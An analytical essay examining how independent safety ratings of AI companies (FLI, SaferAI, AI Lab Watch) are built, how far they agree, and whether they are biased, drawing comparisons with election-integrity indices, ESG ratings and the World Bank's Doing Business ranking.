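Most of the seven reviewers have taken public positions on AI risk. Stuart Russell, Sharon Li and David Krueger signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, which called for making reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Russell also supports the Superintelligence Statement, and FLI's announcement quotes him defending it as a simple demand for adequate safety measures (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Sneha Revanur leads a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Axios reported that several panel members share significant concerns about advanced AI.

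The reviewers share some of their concerns about AI with leaders of the top companies. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and two co-founders of xAI signed the same statement on extinction. Sharing the reviewers' worries was not enough to earn a good grade. xAI got an F, although Elon Musk, who runs it, called AI humanity's biggest existential threat as early as 2014.

The panel may still favour the leading companies, less obviously, through the risks its members care about most. People who worry about losing control of AI tend to value the research and testing that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do, partly because many of their staff share that worry. A reviewer who cares more about concentration of power might prefer a company that lets anyone download and inspect its models.

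FLI would have trouble finding a balanced panel even if it tried, because people who think the danger from AI is exaggerated rarely make a career of studying it. Surveys of democracy scholars have the same problem. Bright Line Watch's results are mildly encouraging, since the experts most involved in measuring democracy were no more pessimistic than their colleagues. But an AI researcher who isn't worried about catastrophe may know little about safety frameworks, whereas political scientists have relevant expertise whether or not they worry about democracy.

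### Mistral's objection and FLI's defence

Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models like its own. Customers can download these models, adapt them and add the safety controls they need. The company also warned against letting a few firms decide in private what is safe for everyone.

The objection has some force, because one indicator measures whether a company stops its customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training, and a company that releases the whole model can do little to prevent that. But Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek also release open models, and they received C-, C- and D- in the domain that includes this indicator, while Mistral received an F. Openness also doesn't explain why Mistral has published no safety framework, although it pledged in 2024 to publish one.

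The Future of Life Institute concedes that panelists' backgrounds "inevitably shape their judgments" but points to its written grading standards, conflict-of-interest check, links between indicators and existing laws, and background information on China.

Written standards reduce arbitrary differences between reviewers, but they can't correct a political lean built into them. The information-sharing standard requires every reviewer to give credit for supporting regulation. Checking for conflicts of interest doesn't help much either if the check covers only money and employment, and FLI apparently does not count campaigning for regulation as a conflict.

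The links to laws are a stronger defence. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days and New York within 72 hours, so a company that rejects FLI's politics still has reason to accept an indicator on incident reporting. The EU's code of practice also asks companies to explain how they intend their models to behave. But no law requires a company to lobby for regulation, endorse the Superintelligence Statement or answer FLI's questionnaire. The defence therefore covers most of the index but not these indicators, which critics have most reason to dispute.

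The background on China is useful because reviewers who knew only the American system might mistake a lack of public promises for a lack of care. As FLI explains, American companies tend to make voluntary commitments, while Chinese companies more often follow government standards and draft laws, and it is not obvious which are the better guide to what a company will do.

Reviewers still seem to value voluntary action more than legally required action. In its recommendations, FLI says the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect their legal environment rather than their own leadership on safety, and calls leaving existential safety to the government "complete passivity". That criticism may be fair, since Chinese law does not yet set binding rules for the most extreme risks. But if two companies run the same test, one because the law demands it and one by choice, the public is equally safe,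 and a reviewer who gives the second more credit is rating its motives.

### Recalculating without the disputed indicators

The simplest way to test whether the questions lean politically is to remove the suspect ones and see how the results change. Outsiders can't remove single indicators from FLI's index, because reviewers grade whole domains, but they can remove the information sharing domain. To do this, they multiply a company's overall score by six, subtract the domain score and divide by five.

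FLI rounds the domain scores down to letters, so each result is a range. Anthropic's B+ could be anything from 3.3 to just under 3.7, so its new score is between (6 × 2.66 − 3.7) / 5 = 2.45 and (6 × 2.66 − 3.3) / 5 = 2.53. The last column also excludes existential safety, because someone who considers that risk imaginary would object to the entire domain.

| Company | Published score | Without information sharing | Without existential safety as well |
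|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.45–2.53 | 2.64–2.84 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.14–2.20 | 2.25–2.42 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.81–1.87 | 1.94–2.09 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.24–1.32 | 1.38–1.66 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.80–0.86 | 0.82–1.07 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.78–0.84 | 0.81–1.06 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.52–0.58 | 0.48–0.73 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.36–0.42 | 0.28–0.53 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.20–0.26 | 0.07–0.32 |

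The top four companies keep their places in both versions. Removing information sharing leaves only the order of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud in doubt. If existential safety is removed too, DeepSeek could also overtake xAI or fall behind Mistral. Removing the domain that contains FLI's policy indicators lowers Mistral's score further, so those indicators don't explain why it is low.

These indicators may matter little within the information-sharing domain. Z.ai answered FLI's survey and its chief executive signed the Superintelligence Statement, while Alibaba Cloud did neither, yet both got a D. Two companies with the same letter grade can differ by at most 0.3 points in that domain, or 0.05 overall. But Z.ai finished only 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud overall, so answering the survey could still have decided fifth place.

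Removing the whole domain is a crude test, because it also discards useful indicators, such as whether companies report serious incidents. FLI could ask its reviewers to grade the domain twice, once with the four disputed indicators and once without. This would take them little extra time, and readers could then choose which version to use.

### Adding reviewers from other camps

To find out whether the raters lean politically, FLI would need some reviewers who understand AI testing but disagree with the current panel about policy, since changing the questions does not reveal this. These reviewers might include developers of open models, security specialists who doubt that AI could cause human extinction, and lawyers who think the new state laws go too far.

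These reviewers should grade the same evidence as everyone else. What matters is whether they see different gaps between the companies, not whether they give higher grades in general. In this example, the first row is close to the published scores and the others are invented:

| Reviewers | Anthropic | Mistral | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current panel | 2.7 | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| Sceptics who are simply more lenient | 3.2 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
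| Sceptics with different priorities | 2.7 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

If the sceptics are only more lenient across the board, Anthropic's lead stays the same. But if they have different priorities and halve the lead, part of it depends on which camp FLI recruits from. Norris's test of partisan experts lacked this kind of comparison, which FLI could make more easily because its reviewers grade all the companies.

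The test would need a fair number of people. Suppose that within each camp, reviewers' opinions of the gap between two companies have a standard deviation of 0.5. With seven reviewers in each camp, the margin on the difference between the camps would be

2.18 × 0.5 × √(2/7) = ±0.58.

FLI could then detect a disagreement as large as the one in the table, but not one of a quarter of a point. It should compare the camps domain by domain. If sceptics agreed with the current panel about risk assessment but disagreed about existential safety, companies could no longer dismiss a poor grade for risk assessment as political.

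## Whether separate ratings agree, and whether checkable facts do better

Another way to test a rating is to compare it with someone else's. If two groups reach similar results, the quirks of either group are less likely to explain them. But this works only if the groups rated independently, because people who rely on the same material can easily make the same mistakes.

Suppose two critics score the same hundred restaurants. Their scores vary partly because the restaurants differ in quality, partly because of something that influences both critics, such as a guidebook, and partly because each critic has quirks. If these influences are unrelated and equally strong for both critics, the correlation between their scores is

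(quality + shared influence) / (quality + shared influence + quirks),

where each term is the variance it causes, a measure of how much it makes the scores differ.

| | Quality | Shared influence | Quirks | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The critics work separately | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Both follow a worthless guidebook | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0.8 |

In the second row the scores contain no information about the food, yet the critics agree just as closely. The only way to tell the two cases apart is to find out how the critics work. The same doubt applies to the PEI index's correlation of 0.82 with V-Dem, since both projects survey political scientists. A measure that doesn't depend on scholars' opinions would be a better check, and one exists for American states.

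### Counting instead of asking

The Elections Performance Index (EPI) rates how well each US state runs its elections, using statistics and facts about state law. The Pew Charitable Trusts, a nonprofit, developed it with election officials and academics, who narrowed about 40 possible indicators down to 17. The MIT Election Data and Science Lab took over in 2017 and now uses 19, according to its *2024 EPI Methodology Report*. The indicators include how long voters wait, what share of people are registered, how many postal ballots officials reject and whether the state requires an audit after the election.

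The EPI scores each indicator from 0 (the worst result any state has had) to 1 (the best) and averages the scores with equal weights. One indicator is the residual vote rate, roughly the share of ballots with no valid vote for the top office. The best rate on record is 0.17% and the worst is 3.85%, so a state with a rate of 1% scores (3.85 − 1) / (3.85 − 0.17) = 0.77. Anyone with the data can repeat this calculation and get the same answer, which nobody can do with an expert's opinion of whether officials were impartial.

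Flavin and Shufeldt (2018), in *Comparing Two Measures of Electoral Integrity in the American States*, found that EIP's state scores for 2016 and Pew's index for 2014 "correlate at a surprisingly low level". They attribute the low correlation to differences in theory and data, and find that each index captures several dimensions of an election. The total scores can therefore disagree even if the parts that cover the same ground agree fairly well.

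Random error alone would not easily produce such a result. If it caused a fifth of the variation in each index and both otherwise measured the same thing, the correlation would still be 0.8, as in the first row of the table. The dates may account for some of the gap, since 2014 was a midterm year and 2016 a presidential one, but the larger reason is probably that the indexes cover different things. Of EIP's 49 statements, 25 concern electoral laws, district boundaries, party registration, campaign media, campaign finance or the aftermath of the result. The EPI covers registering voters and collecting and counting their votes.

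The EPI's most important omission is gerrymandering. Experts gave Wisconsin 3 out of 100 for its district boundaries in 2018, but a state's boundaries don't affect its EPI score. The MIT Election Data and Science Lab also acknowledges that its indicators measure convenience far more than security and integrity, because most of the available data are about convenience.

District boundaries can be assessed with facts. One common measure, the efficiency gap, compares how many votes each party wastes, either on losing candidates or on winners who didn't need them. Suppose five districts have 100 voters each, and party A wins three of them by 60 to 40 and loses the other two by 10 to 90. Party B gets 60% of the vote but only two seats. Party A wastes 50 votes and party B wastes 200, so the gap is 150 out of 500 votes, or 30%. Political scientists disagree about how well this measure separates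 unfair maps from the effects of where people live, so using it in an index would still take some judgment.

Flavin and Shufeldt also examined how the parts of each index relate to what citizens think of their elections. Citizens' opinions can't settle which index is right, because their confidence in an election depends a good deal on whether their side won, and few of them see how officials maintain the register. Flavin and Shufeldt advise researchers to choose carefully between the measures. The EPI is clearly the better choice for finding out whether voters face long queues, but it is useless for assessing gerrymandering.

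### Three rankings of AI companies

Three ratings of AI companies from July 2025 have five companies in common. TIME reported SaferAI's scores, the Future of Life Institute published its second index the same day, and AI Lab Watch (2025) was current as of 13 July.

| Company | SaferAI | FLI | AI Lab Watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% (1st) | 2.64 (1st) | 27% (1st) |
| OpenAI | 33% (2nd) | 2.10 (2nd) | 17% (3rd) |
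| Google DeepMind | 20% (4th) | 1.76 (3rd) | 21% (2nd) |
| Meta | 22% (3rd) | 1.06 (5th) | 5% (4th) |
| xAI | 18% (5th) | 1.23 (4th) | 3% (5th) |

The scores themselves aren't comparable, but the orders are. Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones, is

1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of companies and *d* is the difference between a company's two ranks. For SaferAI and FLI, the calculation is:

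| Company | SaferAI rank | FLI rank | *d* | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Meta | 3 | 5 | −2 | 4 |
| xAI | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The squares add up to 6, so the correlation is 1 − 36/120 = 0.70. The correlation between SaferAI and AI Lab Watch is also 0.70, and the correlation between FLI and AI Lab Watch is 0.80.

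These figures are weaker evidence of agreement than they seem. Five companies can be ranked in 120 different orders, and 14 of those would match FLI's order at least as well as SaferAI's does, so a random order would agree this well about 12% of the time. Much of this agreement also comes from Anthropic's first place. Without Anthropic, the correlation between SaferAI and FLI falls to 0.40.

In an earlier review, from late 2023, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues scored six companies' published policies against 42 practices recommended by the British government. Anthropic also came first there, with 82%, and Meta came last, with 48%, while Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI were within a point of one another. Together, the four ratings are decent evidence that Anthropic publishes more of what raters look for than its competitors do, but much weaker evidence about the order of the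 others.

### Where the ratings overlap

The ratings are not independent of each other. FLI's 2025 index used SaferAI's analysis of the companies' safety frameworks in one of its six domains, and the 2026 edition still draws on SaferAI's indicators and evidence. In their existential safety domain, both editions also use a list of safety research from AI Lab Watch, whose creator, Zach Stein-Perlman, co-authored the 2023 review.

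The overlap with AI Lab Watch may have affected FLI's grades. In July 2025, existential safety was the only domain in which FLI's reviewers graded Google DeepMind above OpenAI, and AI Lab Watch also ranks Google DeepMind higher overall. Google DeepMind may have done more safety research, in which case the reviewers were right to credit it. But if Stein-Perlman's list missed some of OpenAI's work, both ratings would contain the same error.

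Removing each shared domain in turn shows roughly how much it matters. Without the safety frameworks domain, Google DeepMind's score in FLI's 2025 index would be about 1.8, xAI's about 1.2 and Meta's about 1.0. The five companies stay in the same order whether safety frameworks or existential safety is removed, so neither domain alone creates the agreement. The ratings are still not independent, because all the raters also rely heavily on what companies publish about themselves.

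### Why SaferAI put Meta ahead of Google DeepMind

SaferAI and FLI disagree most about Meta, which SaferAI ranked one place above Google DeepMind and FLI ranked two places below it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) attributes such differences to SaferAI's narrow focus on written commitments. Meta's framework describes specific ways its models could contribute to a catastrophe and makes more detailed promises about monitoring them after release. Google DeepMind's framework relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". FLI also gives credit for research and for reports on individual models, of which Google DeepMind has far more.

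SaferAI's past ratings support this explanation. In October 2024, when SaferAI still counted all public documents, Google DeepMind's score was twice Meta's, as Semafor noted. Google DeepMind fell behind Meta after SaferAI narrowed its scope to the frameworks. Meta had also published a framework in the meantime, so the change of scope can't fully explain the reversal.

In the later paper, Meta leads Google DeepMind overall by only 21% to 20%, and Google DeepMind is seven points ahead on risk treatment. Raising that dimension's weight from a quarter to a third, and lowering the others equally, would put Google DeepMind first.

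A difference in scope also can't explain why FLI and SaferAI diverged in the one domain they both cover. In its December 2025 edition, FLI gave Google DeepMind a C+ for its safety framework, up from a D+ five months earlier, and gave Meta a D+. Between the two editions, Google DeepMind had published version 3.0 of its framework, which covers more kinds of risk. But Stelling and colleagues found that the new version was vaguer in several places. For example, it no longer named the committees responsible for oversight, and it allowed the company to justify releasing a model by comparing its risks with those of competitors' models. SaferAI's overall score for Google DeepMind stayed at 20%.

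FLI's reviewers may have given more weight to the wider coverage than to the vaguer promises. Their good opinion of Google DeepMind's other work may also have influenced them.

### The same problem with sustainability ratings

Nine companies are too few to show why ratings disagree in general. The sustainability ratings available to investors cover many more companies, scoring them on their environmental record, their treatment of people and the way they are run. In *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), the economists Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six of these ratings across more than 900 companies. The correlation between pairs of raters averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. Credit ratings from Moody's and Standard & Poor's, which both estimate whether a borrower will repay, have a correlation of about 0.92.

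Berg and his colleagues sorted the raters' 709 indicators into 64 categories and divided the disagreement into three parts:

| Source of disagreement | Share | What it means | Example from AI ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | 56% | Raters score the same category differently | FLI and SaferAI on Google DeepMind's framework |
| Scope | 38% | Raters cover different categories | AI Lab Watch counts safety research and SaferAI does not |
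| Weight | 6% | Raters give the categories different importance | FLI gives existential safety a sixth of the score, and someone else might give it half |

The small share for weights is surprising, since arguments about an index are often about its weights. Most of the disagreement was about what the companies were like. One rater might judge how a company treats its workers by how many leave, and another by how many sue it. Anyone can check both facts, but a company can do well on one and badly on the other.

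Berg and his colleagues attribute part of the measurement problem to what they call a rater effect. When a rater scored a company well in one category, that rater tended to score it well in the others too. The rater's general opinion of the company seemed to influence the individual scores. If the same happens with FLI's reviewers, a company with an impressive research record will get somewhat better grades for its framework and governance than the evidence justifies. FLI could look for this effect in the individual grades, but companies that are careful about one thing are often careful about others, which would produce a similar pattern.

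The shares may well be different for AI companies. Scope probably matters more, because SaferAI reads one document per company while FLI covers topics ranging from privacy to military contracts. But the sustainability ratings suggest that raters might still disagree even if they used a common list of topics.

### What facts can't settle

Unlike opinions, facts don't depend on who answers a survey, and if an index gets one wrong, anybody can point to the mistake. The MIT Election Data and Science Lab lets readers select their own indicators and see how the ranking changes. It also prefers indicators with the same definition from year to year, so that a change in the score reflects a change in the state.

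Even so, one extreme result can affect every state's EPI score, because the best and worst results on record set the ends of each scale. The scale for postal ballots sent out but never returned runs from New Jersey's 43% in 2008, at the bottom, to Indiana's 0.2% in 2016, at the top. A state with a rate of 10% scores 0.77, but it would score 0.51 if New Jersey's rate had been 20% and no other state's had been higher.

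Some facts are also ambiguous. If a state rejects many applications to register, its officials may be incompetent, or many of the applicants may not be entitled to vote. The Lab excluded the most ambiguous indicators but kept some that it thinks deserve more research, including registration rejections. Turnout is also ambiguous, because more people vote when a race is close, whatever officials do.

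Choosing which facts to count can itself be political. Since 2020 the EPI has given credit to states that belong to the Electronic Registration Information Center, through which states compare voter lists. Several Republican-led states have left it since 2022 amid claims that it favours Democrats. Membership is easy to check, but whether a state should lose credit for leaving is a matter of opinion. The Lab avoids part of the problem by designing this indicator to raise members' scores without lowering those of other states.

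Fact is even harder to separate from judgment in ratings of AI companies, including those SaferAI makes with checklists. In July 2025 SaferAI gave Anthropic 25% for naming an owner for every key risk and 75% for its procedures for escalating incidents. In the later paper both scores are 50%, although Anthropic had not changed its framework between the two ratings. The two revisions cancel out, and Anthropic's overall score fell only from 35% to 34%. But someone comparing the individual scores would think that the company had got better at assigning owners to risks and worse at escalating incidents.

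A checkable criterion can also be too easy to meet. All six companies in the 2023 review met the recommendation to "conduct research to advance AI safety". Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues suspected that the government had written it too broadly. An indicator that every company meets adds the same points to every score, so it doesn't help anyone choose between them.

### How the World Bank's ranking went wrong

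The more serious problem with checkable facts is that the people being rated can learn which facts are checked and change only those. For example, a restaurant that knows the inspector looks for a cleaning schedule on the wall can put one up without cleaning anything.

The World Bank's *Doing Business* report is the best-known example. From 2003 it compared how easy it was to run a company in different countries, eventually ranking 190 economies. The Bank asked local lawyers, accountants and other specialists factual questions, such as how many days and how much money a standard company would need to register or get a building permit. Some governments set up special units to improve their rank. India rose from 142nd to 63rd in five years. The Bank used data only from Delhi and Mumbai, so the government could improve India's rank a great deal by changing procedures in those two cities.

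In a 2015 paper, the economists Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett compared the ranking's figures for how long procedures should take by law with the times that businesses reported in the World Bank's own surveys. The legal times were poor predictors of the reported ones. Where rules are strict and enforcement is weak, some firms wait months for a permit, while others make a deal with an official and get one in days. A government could therefore improve its score by rewriting the law, with little effect on most businesses.

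The Bank abandoned the ranking in September 2021 because people inside the Bank had manipulated the data. WilmerHale, a law firm the Bank had hired, reported that month that staff had changed China's data for the 2018 edition under pressure from senior leaders, raising China from 85th to 78th. When the data were changed, the Bank was seeking its members' support for a capital increase. WilmerHale said the pressure had come from aides to the Bank's president and from Kristalina Georgieva, then its chief executive, who denied doing anything improper. It also found improper changes to Saudi Arabia's data in the 2020 edition.

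Every number in *Doing Business* could in principle be checked, but outsiders had no access to the individual answers, and the changes became known only after people inside the Bank reported them. An opinion survey that releases its experts' answers, as EIP does, is easier to audit in this respect than a factual index that keeps its data private.

### Whether AI companies have changed more than their documents

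Ratings of AI companies give the companies many reasons to work on their documents. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) listed twenty ways companies could raise their scores, and fifteen of them involved publishing, disclosing or rewriting something. The next editions of FLI's ratings show what became of the main suggestions.

| What FLI asked for in July 2025 | Companies asked | Position in mid-2026 |
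|---|---|---|
| Publish the full whistleblowing policy | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | Only Anthropic had |
| Publish a safety framework | Z.ai, DeepSeek | Neither had |
| Do more risk assessment and publish the results | Meta, xAI, Z.ai, DeepSeek | Meta's grade rose from D to D+ and xAI's from F to D-; the others still had an F |
| Publish a concrete plan for controlling human-level AI | All seven | None had an explicit strategy |

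This is a weak response, considering that FLI described the steps as fairly modest. Z.ai promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish a framework and still has not done so, despite repeated low grades. Companies were more willing to answer questions, which doesn't commit them to anything. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta ignored FLI's survey in the summer of 2025 but answered it in 2026.

SaferAI's ratings appear to show more progress. Between October 2024 and July 2025, xAI's score rose from 0% to 18% and Meta's from 14% to 22%. MLex's *AI companies' risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025) described developers as generally improving their risk-management practices. But SaferAI read only the developers' frameworks, and its method became more detailed after the first round. xAI and Meta had also promised governments in Seoul to publish a framework, so the ratings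 may have contributed little to their higher scores.

xAI's next steps suggest that a safety framework can do little to bind the company that wrote it. Its draft framework set specific limits on dangerous capabilities. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's limits for cyberattacks, and in August it published a final version of the framework without those limits. The final version also replaced a commitment to have outsiders test xAI's safeguards with a statement that xAI "may" give them access to unredacted documents. Stelling and colleagues lowered several of xAI's scores because of these changes, but its total fell only from 18% to 16%.

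Anthropic's case is less clear. Days before releasing its Claude 4 models in May 2025, the company removed a commitment to protect such models against insider threats. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, told TIME that this was "very bad process", and the change helped lower Anthropic's score from SaferAI. In February 2026 Anthropic also dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally, this time with a long public explanation. Yet FLI's grade for its safety framework rose from C in July 2025 to C+ in December and B- in 2026. FLI's reviewers condemned the retreat from such pledges as "moving the goalposts", as Axios reported, but they also credited Anthropic with a comparatively detailed framework and a commitment to outside audits. A company can therefore get a better grade for a more detailed framework even after dropping its most demanding promise.

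Companies that are not close to building the most powerful models may find it especially easy to write ambitious documents. On 16 of SaferAI's 65 criteria, a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI has the best score. G42, for example, gets 90% for its risk committee, while Anthropic and OpenAI get 0%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the leaders could learn from such companies, but also that the smaller ones may face less pressure to do what they write.

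The best evidence of a change in practice is probably Meta's higher grade for risk assessment in 2026, which followed an increase in its testing, but it is uncertain whether ratings caused that increase. The Future of Life Institute notes that companies were updating their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe, and the same deadlines gave Meta a reason to test more. To separate the effect of ratings from that of laws, researchers would need to compare rated companies with similar unrated ones, but almost all leading developers are now rated.
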